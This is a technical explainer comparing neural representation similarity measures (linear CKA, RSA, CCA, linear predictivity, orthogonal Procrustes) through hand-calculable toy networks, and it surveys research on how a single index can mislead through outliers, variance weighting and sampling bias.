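# Comparing neural representations with several similarity measures instead of one index

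## What is a neural representation, and what does a similarity index compute?

Representational similarity is how closely the activity inside an artificial neural network matches that of another network, or of a brain, when both receive the same inputs. An artificial neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit turns the numbers it receives into a single number, its activation, and passes it to the next layer. Training adjusts the connections between units from a random starting point, so two networks that learn the same task end up with different connections and activations. Researchers compare the activations to find out whether the networks still organise their inputs in the same way. They also compare two layers of one network, a large model with a small one, and a model with a region of the brain.

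The result is usually one number, called a similarity index, and most often it is centered kernel alignment (CKA). The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes more than thirty measures, and many of them give different numbers for the same pair of networks. An example small enough to calculate by hand shows why.

### The activation matrix

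Suppose network A receives four images and a researcher records three units in one of its layers. The numbers here are invented.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Dog | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Truck | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The layer's representation is this table of its activations over a fixed set of inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. Each row is a point in a space with one axis per unit. In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a brain region the same way, with neurons as the axes and each visible object as a point. Each column holds one unit's activations across all the images. In network A, unit 1 separates animals from vehicles, unit 2 separates the cat from the dog, and unit 3 separates the car from the truck.

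Network B started from different random values and learned the same three responses in a different order. Its unit 1 behaves like A's unit 3, its unit 2 like A's unit 1, and its unit 3 like A's unit 2. Correlating the two tables column by column (first with first, and so on) gives exactly zero for all three pairs, although B contains everything that A contains. Real networks are harder to compare, because a unit may have no counterpart in the other network and the two layers may have different numbers of units. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) write in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that there is no shared coordinate system, so there is nothing to correlate.

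The rows do match across the two tables, so row one is the cat in both. Every measure discussed below depends on this match, so the choice of rows matters a good deal. Khaous and Wisniewski compared speech models in fifteen languages on how well they reproduce the acoustic layout of vowels. Swapping vowel categories while keeping their number fixed changed the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average, whereas the gap they set out to measure was 0.0545.

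Researchers usually centre and scale the matrix before comparing it with another, and Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) call both steps standard practice in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. Centring subtracts each column's mean from its entries, which removes the activity that all the images have in common. Network A's column means are 3, 1 and 1, so the cat's row changes from (5, 2, 1) to (2, 1, 0), the dog's becomes (2, −1, 0), the car's (−2, 0, 1) and the truck's (−2, 0, −1). The dot product of two rows (multiply matching entries and add up) is a simple measure of how similar the network's responses to two images are. For cat and car it is 9 on the raw numbers, which makes them look related only because all their activations are positive. After centring it is −4. Scaling divides the whole matrix by its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared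 entries, so that a network with generally larger activations does not count as different for that reason alone.

### Which changes should leave the score alone?

Centring and scaling representations already means deciding that their average level and overall size do not matter. Such a decision is called an invariance. A measure is invariant to a change if making that change to either representation leaves the measure's value the same. Klabunde and colleagues define invariance for whole groups of changes, which can be ordered so that each group includes every change in the one before it and some others.

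The most limited transformation is permutation, the reordering of units. Almost every measure is unchanged by it, since the order in which a program stores its units is arbitrary. Soft matching, which pairs individual units across two systems, is unchanged by permutation but not by the broader transformations.

The next transformations are rotations and reflections, which mathematicians call orthogonal transformations. If we rotate network A's space by 45 degrees in the plane of units 2 and 3, the new unit 2 has a value of about 0.7 for the cat and the car and −0.7 for the dog and the truck. No unit now separates just the cat from the dog, but every distance and angle between the four points is unchanged. A score that is unaffected by the rotation therefore suits a researcher who cares about the arrangement of the images, but not one who cares about what single units do. Klabunde and colleagues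 give the example of word representations built so that each axis runs between two opposites, such as "bright" and "dark". Using such a score there would be a mistake, because rotation destroys the meaning of the axes.

The third rung is any invertible linear map, which can stretch, squeeze or shear the space in a way that another linear map can undo. This does change the arrangement. In network A, the squared distance from cat to dog is 4 and from cat to car is 18. Multiplying unit 1 by 0.1 reduces the squared distance from cat to car to 2.16 and leaves cat to dog at 4. The car is now closer to the cat than the dog is, but no information is lost, because multiplying unit 1 by 10 restores the original values.

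Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, thought a similarity index should treat those two versions of network A as the same. They treated a layer as the subspace that its units' columns span, meaning every pattern that can be made by adding the columns together in any proportions, and an invertible map does not change that subspace. There is also a practical argument for this view. The next layer begins by multiplying the activations by a matrix of weights, so a suitable change to those weights cancels the stretching exactly and keeps the network's output the same.

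### Linear CKA, step by step

CKA is invariant to rotation, reflection and overall scaling, but not to invertible linear maps in general. It avoids having to match units between networks by first measuring how similar each pair of images is within each network, then comparing those similarities across the networks.

A third network, C, has two units. Its centred rows are cat (1, 2), dog (1, −2), car (−1, 2) and truck (−1, −2). Unit 1 separates animals from vehicles, as in A, but unit 2, whose values are twice as large, separates the small member of each pair from the large one. The calculation for A and C is as follows.

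1. Centre the columns of both matrices. Call the results $X$ and $Y$.
2. For each network, take the dot product of every image with every image. This gives two tables of four rows and four columns, $K = XX^{\mathsf T}$ and $L = YY^{\mathsf T}$, known as Gram matrices. The number of units has dropped out. In $K$ the entry for cat and dog is 3; in $L$ it is −3.
3. Multiply each entry of $K$ by the matching entry of $L$ and add up the products. For A and C the sum is 96.
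4. Divide by the sizes of the two tables, the square roots of their summed squared entries. These are $\sqrt{264}$ and $\sqrt{272}$, whose product is about 268. The result is 0.36.

In one line:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F}=\frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$$

The subscript $F$ denotes the matrix size defined in step 4. The second form computes the same value from products between units, which is faster when there are fewer units than inputs. CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes it as essentially the angle between the two Gram matrices. Networks A and B differ only in the order of their units, so their Gram matrices are identical and their CKA is exactly 1.

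The "kernel" in CKA is the function that scores how similar two inputs are. With the plain dot product as the kernel, the measure is linear CKA, which is what "CKA" means here unless stated otherwise. Other versions use different kernels, estimators or conventions, and Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), who maintain a software library of similarity measures, found at least 12 variants of CKA in use.

### Three other measures on the same two networks

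Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, builds a table of dissimilarities between every pair of inputs for each system, then correlates the two tables, often by rank. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of units in each network so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds the next best pair of sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on, and the score is the average of those correlations. Linear predictivity is the share of variance in one representation that a linear regression on the other explains.

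| Measure | A against C |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.36 |
| RSA, rank correlation of distances | 0.00 |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.00 |
| Linear predictivity, C from A | 1.00 |
| Linear predictivity, A from C | 0.90 |

So the two networks are unrelated, somewhat alike or identical, depending on the row. None of these values is an error.

CCA and the prediction of C from A both score 1, and would do so however C responded to the images. After centring, patterns over four images can vary in only three independent ways, and network A's three units cover all three, so every unit in any other network is a weighted sum of A's units. Predicting A from C scores below 1 because C's two units cannot reproduce everything in A's three. Such asymmetry is normal for regression scores. In *Mind over metrics*, an essay in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Alex Williams warns against treating these scores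 as measures of similarity. A high regression score means that one system carries the information needed to reconstruct the other, whereas a high CKA or RSA score means that the two systems arrange the information in the same way.

CCA gives 1.00 and CKA gives 0.36 because they weight principal components differently. A principal component is a direction in activation space, and components are ranked by how much of the variance lies along them. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that both indices add up the squared overlaps between the principal components of one representation and those of the other. CCA counts all the overlaps equally, while CKA multiplies each one by the variance along both directions. Networks A and C both separate animals from vehicles and split items by size, but the animal-vehicle split accounts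 for 16 of the 20 units of variance in A and only 4 of 20 in C, where the size split accounts for the rest. This difference in variance lowers CKA but doesn't affect CCA.

*An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that RSA and CKA, though they look different in the table, coincide under the right settings. The squared distance between inputs $i$ and $j$ is $K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$. Centring the table of squared distances along both its rows and its columns removes the first two terms, because one is constant along each row and the other along each column. This leaves −2 times the centred Gram matrix. Both networks have the same factor of −2, so it cancels when we compare the centred tables by their cosine (the calculation in steps 3 and 4 above). RSA with squared Euclidean distances, centring and a cosine comparison is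 therefore exactly linear CKA.

Most people who run RSA skip the centring, which changes the score. For networks A and C, the cosine of the uncentred distance tables is 0.74, twice the CKA. Distances are never negative, so two uncentred distance tables always have some similarity. Williams gives a case with three stimuli in which CKA is 0 and uncentred RSA is about one third, the lowest uncentred score possible for three points in a plane. The proof does not extend to rank correlation, the version in the table above, which many neuroscientists prefer because it does not assume a linear relation between the two sets of distances.

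### How CKA became the default

RSA dates from 2008. In the late 2010s, machine learning researchers mostly used CCA, particularly a variant that Raghu and colleagues called SVCCA. SVCCA first discards the weakest directions in each layer, keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA to the rest. Researchers had good reason to think in terms of directions, because in one 512-unit layer of an image classifier, the 25 leading directions that SVCCA found were enough for nearly the full accuracy.

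Kornblith and colleagues criticised CCA's invariance to invertible linear maps. Their theorem generalises what happened with network A. Suppose two representations of the same $n$ inputs each have at least $n$ units and linearly independent rows (no row is a weighted sum of the others). Each matrix can be made square and invertible by adding rows. The inverse of the first completed matrix times the second is then an invertible map that takes the first representation exactly to the second. An index that is invariant to every invertible linear map must therefore give both representations the same score against any third. This is a practical problem because some layers of convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time, have more units than the training set has examples.

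They also argued that an index should not discard the scale of directions, because scale affects learning and is consistent across networks. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the connections, learns faster along directions of high variance, so stretching the activations changes what a network goes on to learn, whereas rotating them generally does not. Networks trained from different random starts also share their largest principal components.

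A simple test probably did most to popularize CKA. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for the five variants of CCA.

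People cite those figures more often than the results in the same paper's appendix for Transformers, the design behind today's language models. Every index passed the test on Transformers. Kornblith and colleagues took measurements at four points in a layer, and at three of them CCA scored by mean squared correlation identified layers more accurately than linear CKA did (95.2% against 73.6% at one point). That comparison used 75,804 words and word fragments as inputs, far more than such a layer has units, so the theorem did not apply. The case against CCA is strong when inputs are scarce, but with plentiful inputs it depends on whether scale should count, and people still disagree about that. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) starts from identifiability, the question of how far a model's outputs determine what is inside it, and finds invariance to linear maps the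 most natural choice.

CKA nevertheless became the main index in practice. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on whether models converge as they grow, calls it "a dominant tool", and Williams's essay calls it the "de facto standard" in machine learning. Although it can mislead, it takes little compute, works on layers of any two widths, and has few settings to choose.

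### Alike inside, alike in behaviour

All of these measures compare activations. Functional similarity is similarity in models' outputs, errors, and accuracy on new data. It is easier to define because outputs have fixed meanings. If the third output of two classifiers is the score for "truck", a researcher can compare those outputs directly, without any invariance. Klabunde and colleagues point out that invariance would be harmful here, because a measure that ignores the order of outputs would treat two classifiers as equivalent when each is certain of a different class. The simplest functional measure is disagreement, the share of inputs to which two models assign different labels.

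Neither kind of similarity guarantees the other, as the toy networks show. If network A's last layer uses only unit 1, A sorts the four images into animals and vehicles. If an exact copy of A has a last layer that adds units 2 and 3, the copy sorts them into small and large. The two models have identical activations and a CKA of 1, but they disagree on half the images if the first label of one corresponds to the first label of the other. If the last layers of A and C each use only their own network's unit 1, the two models agree on every image, even though their CKA is 0.36. According to Klabunde and colleagues, the only fairly safe inference is that if two models behave differently and their final layers do not account for the difference, their representations must differ somewhere.

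The invariances and weighting of a similarity measure determine which aspects of two representations it compares, so a single score covers only those aspects. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) makes the same point about studies of converging models, where a rise in one score does not imply that the representations have become more alike in every respect. One remedy is to report several measures, as Williams urges neuroscientists to do. But of the three tools that come up most often as companions to CKA, only orthogonal Procrustes distance also compares two representations. It is the distance left between them after the best rotation or reflection of one onto the other. Activation sparsity describes a single system, by how few units respond strongly to an input or how few inputs drive a unit. A two-dimensional plot only displays the activations, and readers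 must judge for themselves how alike two plots are.

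## How can a single index give the wrong answer?

A similarity index can be low for two representations that serve a network equally well, and it can be high when one representation lacks much of what the other contains. CKA is open to both errors because a few large activations can determine the score. The entries of a Gram matrix grow with the square of the activations, and CKA then multiplies those entries together.

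### Moving a few points can make a copy look unrelated

Suppose the three-unit network A gains a fourth unit, whose activation is 1,000 for the cat and zero for the other three images. If the next layer's weights on that unit are zero, the network's output stays the same for every image. But the CKA between the old layer and the new one is only 0.41.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general version of this result. Take a centred representation $X$ of $n$ inputs and make a copy. In the copy, leave a subset $S$ of the points in place and move all the others a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

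$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA}(X,X_c)=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D},\qquad D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

- $\rho$ is the share of the points that stay in place.
- $\bar{x}_S$ is the average position of those points in the original, so the second factor compares its squared distance from the centre with that of a typical point.
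- $D$, the participation ratio, is an effective number of dimensions. The $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal components. $D$ is 100 if the variance is spread evenly over 100 directions, and 1 if it all lies along one.

The formula does not include the direction of the move, so any direction gives the same limit. When $c$ is large, the $c^2$ terms dominate the copy's Gram matrix, which then effectively encodes only which points moved and which stayed. CKA is therefore comparing the full arrangement of the original points with a split into two groups.

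The original is centred, so the limit is the same if $S$ stands for the points that move. For one outlier among 10,000 inputs, $S$ can therefore be the outlier alone, and the first factor is 1/9,999. The second factor is 1 if the outlier started at a typical distance from the centre, and the third is 10 if variance is spread evenly over 100 directions. The limit is then 0.001, even though the other 9,999 points have not moved.

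The outlier has to be extreme. Under the same assumptions, CKA is still about 0.67 when the point has moved 32 times the typical distance from the centre, and falls to about 0.1 at 100 times. Moving a larger group of points lowers CKA similarly at much shorter distances.

The next layer can be unaffected by the shift because each of its units starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations. If $w$ is a unit's weight vector and $v$ is the direction of the shift, moving a point from $x$ to $x+cv$ changes the unit's sum from $w\cdot x$ to $w\cdot x+c\,(w\cdot v)$. The added term $c\,(w\cdot v)$ is zero whenever $w$ is perpendicular to $v$, however large $c$ is. If the next layer has fewer units than the current one, at least one direction is perpendicular to all of its weight vectors.

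### Changing CKA while keeping the accuracy

In their simplest experiment, Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional cube and another 10,000 from a second cube beside it, then moved the second cube away. The points within each cube kept their positions relative to one another, and the two cubes stayed separate. Yet CKA between the original and shifted data quickly fell below 0.2 (the formula gives a limit of about 0.11). CKA with a nonlinear kernel that gives nearby points more weight also fell, except when the kernel was so narrow that it captured only very local relationships.

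They repeated the test on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They took the activations for 10,000 images from the last layer before the output and found the flat boundaries that best separate the ten classes. They then moved one class parallel to those boundaries. CKA quickly fell to near zero, although a single linear classifier still labelled more than 90% of the images correctly from both the original and the shifted activations.

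Researchers often summarise a network by its CKA map, a grid with the CKA of every pair of layers. Davari and colleagues also altered trained networks directly, training them further to bring this map close to a chosen target while keeping the networks' outputs close to the original ones. The table gives the resulting accuracies for a vision Transformer and for the convolutional network, which was also tested on images with noise, blur and other corruptions.

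| Target for the CKA map | Convolutional network | Same network, corrupted images | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| High between first and last layers | 85.4% | 65.7% | 88.3% |
| High between all layers | 85.5% | 66.0% | 88.5% |
| Low between all layers | 85.4% | 65.5% | 85.2% |

Only the last change to the Transformer lowered accuracy by more than about half a percentage point. Other targets were pictures, including a Christmas tree and a carrot, and the networks whose maps resembled them had accuracies of 85.3% to 85.7%. Versions of a 34-layer image classifier up to five times the normal width took on nearly the same map as the normal-width network, with accuracies of 93.2% to 94.1%, compared with 93.7% to 93.9% originally.

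When Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of one altered network, they saw that part of a single class had moved far from everything else. The training goals did not require this, but optimisation still produced the kind of shift that the theorem describes.

Accuracy is a coarse check on function, since two classifiers with equal accuracy can misclassify different images. These manipulations were also deliberate, and Davari and colleagues say that such shifts may never occur in many applications. They are mainly concerned about models whose training the researcher did not control, such as pretrained models downloaded from the internet.

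In some ordinary networks, a few outlying images dominate the CKA score. Very deep or wide image classifiers often contain long runs of layers with CKA near 1, which form a bright block on a map of the similarity between layers. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the block to a small group of images that produce very large activations. In one training run of a 164-layer network these images had blue backgrounds, and in another they had white ones. Leaving out the 10% most dominant images removed the block in all three runs examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough. So a small share of the images made the layers of one network look alike, and made them look unlike the same layers of a network trained from another random start. Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks that had no block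 and were no less accurate on new images.

Language models have outliers as well. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) locates them at the first token of a text (tokens are the words and word fragments a model reads) and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), activations reach about 8,000 in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of models with such extreme values, one or two principal components can account for 50% to 90% of the variance. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of how language models respond to altered text, therefore drops the five highest-variance units before computing CKA. This makes the score less sensitive to outliers, but it then describes a representation without those units.

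Whether a low CKA is an error in these cases depends on what the researcher wants to know. Moving a point changes the geometry, and CKA reflects that change, but a low score doesn't show that the two networks work differently. Because one input in 10,000 can determine the score, it is also a poor summary of the geometry of the other inputs.

### Why CKA can be 0.999 with a sixth of the variance missing

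The opposite error comes from how CKA weights principal components. A singular value decomposition writes a centred representation as $X=U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$. Each column of $U$ is a pattern of activity across the inputs, and the matching column of $V$ gives the combination of units that produces it. The singular value $\sigma_i$ on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ is the pattern's strength, and the variance along that component is proportional to $\sigma_i^2$.

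Suppose a second representation $Y$ has the same patterns $U$ with different strengths $\tau_i$. CKA then works out as follows.

1. The Gram matrix of $X$ is $K=XX^{\mathsf T}=U\Sigma^2U^{\mathsf T}$. The matrix $V$ drops out, since $V^{\mathsf T}V$ is the identity. The Gram matrix $L$ of $Y$ has the same form, with $\tau_i^2$ in place of $\sigma_i^2$.
2. Multiplying matching entries of $K$ and $L$ and adding up gives $\sum_i\sigma_i^2\tau_i^2$, because different columns of $U$ are perpendicular.
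3. The sizes of the two matrices are $\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}$ and $\sqrt{\sum_i\tau_i^4}$.

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2\tau_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}\,\sqrt{\sum_i\tau_i^4}}$$

If $Y$ is $X$ with some components deleted, this reduces to $\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S} \sigma_i^4 \,/\, \sum_i \sigma_i^4}$, where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $X$ and $S$ is the set of components that remain in $Y$.

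Suppose representation A has one singular value of 10 and twenty of 1, and representation B keeps only the component with singular value 10. A's total variance is 100 + 20 = 120, so B loses a sixth of it. But CKA depends on the fourth powers of the singular values, which are 10,000 for the large component and 20 for all the small ones together. The CKA of A and B is therefore $\sqrt{10{,}000/10{,}020}$, or about 0.999, whereas orthogonal Procrustes alignment gives a similarity of 0.91.

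B has lost the twenty smallest of A's 21 components, so a linear readout of B could recover none of those twenty patterns. Deleting the large component instead and keeping the twenty small ones gives a CKA of 0.045. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt found that CKA was similarly insensitive to deleting low-variance components from the language model BERT.

*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the inputs form two clusters and some of the points within one cluster swap places. The swap changes which points are neighbours, but CKA between the original and shuffled versions still tends to 1 as the distance between the clusters grows.

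Networks that have learned very different things can also get high similarity scores. Davari and colleagues compared three networks of the same design: one trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained to memorise random labels, and one with no training at all. CKA between their early layers was high, but the filters in those layers looked completely different. Probes trained on these layers also showed that the features were not equally useful for classifying the images. CKA was probably high because early layers largely preserve the arrangement of the input images, whatever the network has learned.

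### Random data that scores close to 1

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) asked how much of a brain recording a dataset must reproduce to get a high similarity score. They started with a matrix of random numbers the same shape as the recording. Because the similarity measures are smooth functions of that matrix, a computer can calculate how to change each number to raise the score. They repeated this adjustment until the score was close to 1.

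Researchers used five sets of recordings from monkeys. At each stage, they trained a linear decoder to read a feature of the experiment from the artificial data and compared its accuracy with that of a decoder trained on the real recording.

| Brain area | Neurons | What the decoder had to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal cortex | 727 | Whether the monkey had to judge colour or motion |
| Frontal eye field | 1,220 | Whether the monkey had to judge colour or motion |
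| Primary motor cortex | 141 | Which of eight directions the monkey reached in |
| Inferior temporal cortex | 168 | Which of eight kinds of object was in the image |
| Visual areas V1 and V2 | 205 | Whether the image was a texture or noise |

The clearest failure was in data from the frontal eye field, recorded while a monkey viewed moving coloured dots after a cue told it which property to judge. Even when CKA between the artificial and neural data was close to 1, a decoder could not recover the cued property from the artificial data as accurately as from the neurons. Plain linear regression failed in the same way. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, could also score near 1 at some penalty settings while the artificial data lacked this information, even when it was tested on conditions left out of the fit.

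To find the cause, Cloos and colleagues tracked how well the artificial data reproduced each principal component of its target. They first used a target with two components, one with much lower variance than the other. Optimising angular Procrustes (orthogonal Procrustes distance converted to a score from 0 to 1) reproduced the weaker component early, while optimising CKA reproduced it only at high scores. The difference disappeared when the two components had equal variance. The same pattern appeared with the real recordings and with random Gaussian data that had the same variances, so the distribution of variance across components largely determines which ones appear first.

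They also replaced one component of each recording at a time with noise of equal variance. CKA is then approximately $\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where $k$ is the replaced component, and the measured scores closely matched this formula. In the example above, replacing one of A's small components with noise would reduce CKA by only 0.0001.

The score that counts as good depends on the measure and the recording. Cloos and colleagues looked for a threshold by noting the score at which the decoder's accuracy had risen 90% of the way from chance to its accuracy on the real neurons. For the prefrontal recordings, that score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. For angular Procrustes, it was 0.5 in prefrontal cortex but above 0.8 in the frontal eye field, although the monkeys were doing nearly the same task.

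Rankings of networks by their similarity to the brain were no more stable. Cloos and colleagues trained recurrent networks, whose activations feed back into the network at each time step, on simplified versions of the two dot tasks. The networks varied across three architectures and three activation functions. The top-ranked network depended on whether the researchers used angular Procrustes, CKA or ridge regression.

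The choice of measure also affected whether the networks appeared to be good matches for the recording. Some measures scored most of the networks below a baseline, and others did not. One baseline compared separate groups of neurons from the same recording. The other compared the recording with its own average over all trials and conditions, which keeps the rise and fall of activity over time but nothing about what the monkey saw or chose. A network that scores below this second baseline is less similar to the recording than a version with all the task information removed.

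The experiment shows that a high CKA score alone does not guarantee that a model has the properties that matter. Because it used optimised random numbers rather than trained networks, it does not show how often real models score highly without those properties.

### Which faults belong to CKA?

The fourth powers are specific to CKA. In the noise-replacement test, CKA fell with the square of the component's variance, while normalised Bures similarity, a close relative of Procrustes distance, fell in proportion to the variance itself. Some researchers use angular CKA, which converts the score to an angle and so spreads out values near 1. For A and B, it turns 0.999 into 0.97. But it ranks pairs of representations in the same order as CKA, because a higher CKA always gives a higher angular CKA.

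Sensitivity to outliers is more widespread. Soares and colleagues displaced 2% of the points in a representation and compared the result with the original. As the displacement grew, CKA and two measures based on shared nearest neighbours fell to near zero, while two variants of CCA declined less. Their version of the neighbour measures finds neighbours by dot product, so one point very far from the origin can become a neighbour of many others.

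The index that Soares and colleagues propose stayed at about 0.94. It takes three inputs at a time, checks whether the same one of the first two is closer to the third in both representations, and reports the share of triples that match. An outlier can affect only the triples that include it. But this index also misses some changes. In their example, four points lie on a line in two distant pairs, one with a gap of 1 and the other with a gap of 2. Halving the wider gap makes the two gaps equal but leaves the index at exactly 1.

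Activity with no role in the task can also hide a shared solution. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) needed a similarity measure to penalise so that they could train networks to solve a task differently from a reference network. They showed that a network could copy the reference solution and still push CKA and RSA arbitrarily close to 0 by adding enough irrelevant activity. Predicting the new network's activity from the reference network's had the same weakness, but CCA and prediction in the opposite direction did not.

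*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating units can lower the CKA between networks that compute exactly the same function. If one of a network's small components sits on a single unit, replacing that unit with 10,000 identical copies reduces the CKA with the original network to 0.02.

Small samples distort most measures. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random matrices as the number of units grows relative to the number of inputs. With $d$ independent random units in each system and $n$ inputs, its expected value is about $d/(n+d)$. For 1,000 inputs, that is 0.5 with 1,000 units and 0.9 with 9,000. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* finds that chance scores also rise with width for Procrustes and other measures built on all pairwise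 distances. For measures of shared neighbours, chance scores depend instead on the number of neighbours counted.

Corrections can err in the other direction. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) reports that a popular corrected estimate of CKA can be arbitrarily small for perfectly aligned systems when researchers sample both inputs and neurons sparsely.

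Any index, however well chosen, reduces thousands of relationships between inputs to one number. Some very different pairs of representations will therefore get the same score, and the score doesn't show which relationships produced it. For this reason, Davari and colleagues extend their warning to other similarity measures and advise using several.

A second measure helps only if it can differ from the first. Cloos and colleagues tested this by adjusting random data to bring two scores as close as possible to a pair of target values at once, and repeating this over a grid of targets to map which combinations can occur. CKA and the uncentred form of RSA were largely independent, so a high value of one did not guarantee a high value of the other.

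For the frontal eye field recordings, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but a high CKA could occur with a wide range of Procrustes scores. This result depends on the optimiser having found every possible combination of the two scores, and on the recording chosen as the target. On this evidence, CKA adds little when the Procrustes score is high, but the Procrustes score is still needed when CKA is high.

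## What does orthogonal Procrustes alignment measure?

Orthogonal Procrustes distance measures the difference that remains between two representations after one is rotated or reflected to match the other as closely as possible. It treats each representation as a rigid cloud of points, so the alignment cannot stretch either one. Peter Schönemann published the solution for finding the best rotation or reflection in *Psychometrika* in 1966. In work on neural networks, *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* calls the distance "classical but often overlooked".

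### Finding the best rotation

Let $X$ and $Y$ be two representations of the same inputs with the same number of units, both centred and scaled so that their squared entries sum to 1. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the orthogonal matrix $Q$ (a rotation, a reflection or both) that minimises $\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F$. The search must include reflections because the order of units is arbitrary and swapping two units is a reflection.

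1. Expanding the square gives $\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(X^{\mathsf T}YQ)$. Rotation does not change the size of $Y$, so only the last term depends on $Q$. The trace, written tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and here it equals the sum of the products of matching entries in $X$ and $YQ$. The best $Q$ makes it as large as possible.
2. The singular value decomposition of the cross-product is $X^{\mathsf T}Y=PSR^{\mathsf T}$, where $P$ and $R$ are orthogonal and $S$ has the singular values $s_i$ on its diagonal.
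3. Substituting this into the trace gives $\mathrm{tr}(SZ)=\sum_i s_iZ_{ii}$, with $Z=R^{\mathsf T}QP$. A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so no entry of $Z$ can exceed 1.
4. The sum is therefore largest when $Z$ is the identity matrix, which happens when $Q=RP^{\mathsf T}$. The trace is then the sum of the singular values, called the nuclear norm and written $\lVert X^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_*$.

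$$\min_Q\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_*$$

When both matrices are scaled to Frobenius norm 1, the squared Procrustes distance is $2-2\lVert X^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_*$. The nuclear norm $\lVert X^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_*$ is then the cosine of the angle between the two representations after alignment, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

To compare toy network A, which has three units, with C, which has two, we give C a third unit that is always zero. The cross-product of the unscaled matrices has singular values of 8 and about 5.66, which sum to about 13.66. Each network's squared size is 20, so the aligned cosine is 13.66/20, or 0.68. The best rotation leaves C's first unit on A's first axis, since both separate animals from vehicles. It turns C's second unit, which separates small from large, to the diagonal between A's second and third axes. After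 the rotation, the cat is at about (1, 1.4, 1.4) in C and at (2, 1, 0) in A.

CKA uses the same two singular values but squares them before adding them. The squares sum to 96, matching the earlier result from the Gram matrices, and the CKA is 0.36.

### How much does a weak component count?

Procrustes gives weak components more weight than CKA does because it doesn't square the singular values. In the earlier deletion example, representation A has one singular value of 10 and twenty of 1, and representation B keeps only the largest component. Their cross-product has one non-zero singular value, 100, and their Frobenius norms are $\sqrt{120}$ and 10. The aligned cosine is therefore 100/109.5, or 0.913, while CKA is 0.999.

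When two representations share the same patterns across inputs and differ only in their strengths $\sigma_i$ and $\tau_i$, the singular values of the cross-product are the products $\sigma_i\tau_i$. The Procrustes formula then becomes a sum of squared gaps:

$$\sum_i\sigma_i^2+\sum_i\tau_i^2-2\sum_i\sigma_i\tau_i=\sum_i(\sigma_i-\tau_i)^2$$

Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) show in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that CKA can also be written in terms of a squared distance. If both Gram matrices are scaled to have Frobenius norm 1, the squared distance between them is $2-2\,\mathrm{CKA}$. This distance depends on gaps between squared singular values, and squaring makes the small values much smaller. Each component missing from B adds 0.0083 to the squared Procrustes distance but only 0.0001 to $2-2\,\mathrm{CKA}$.

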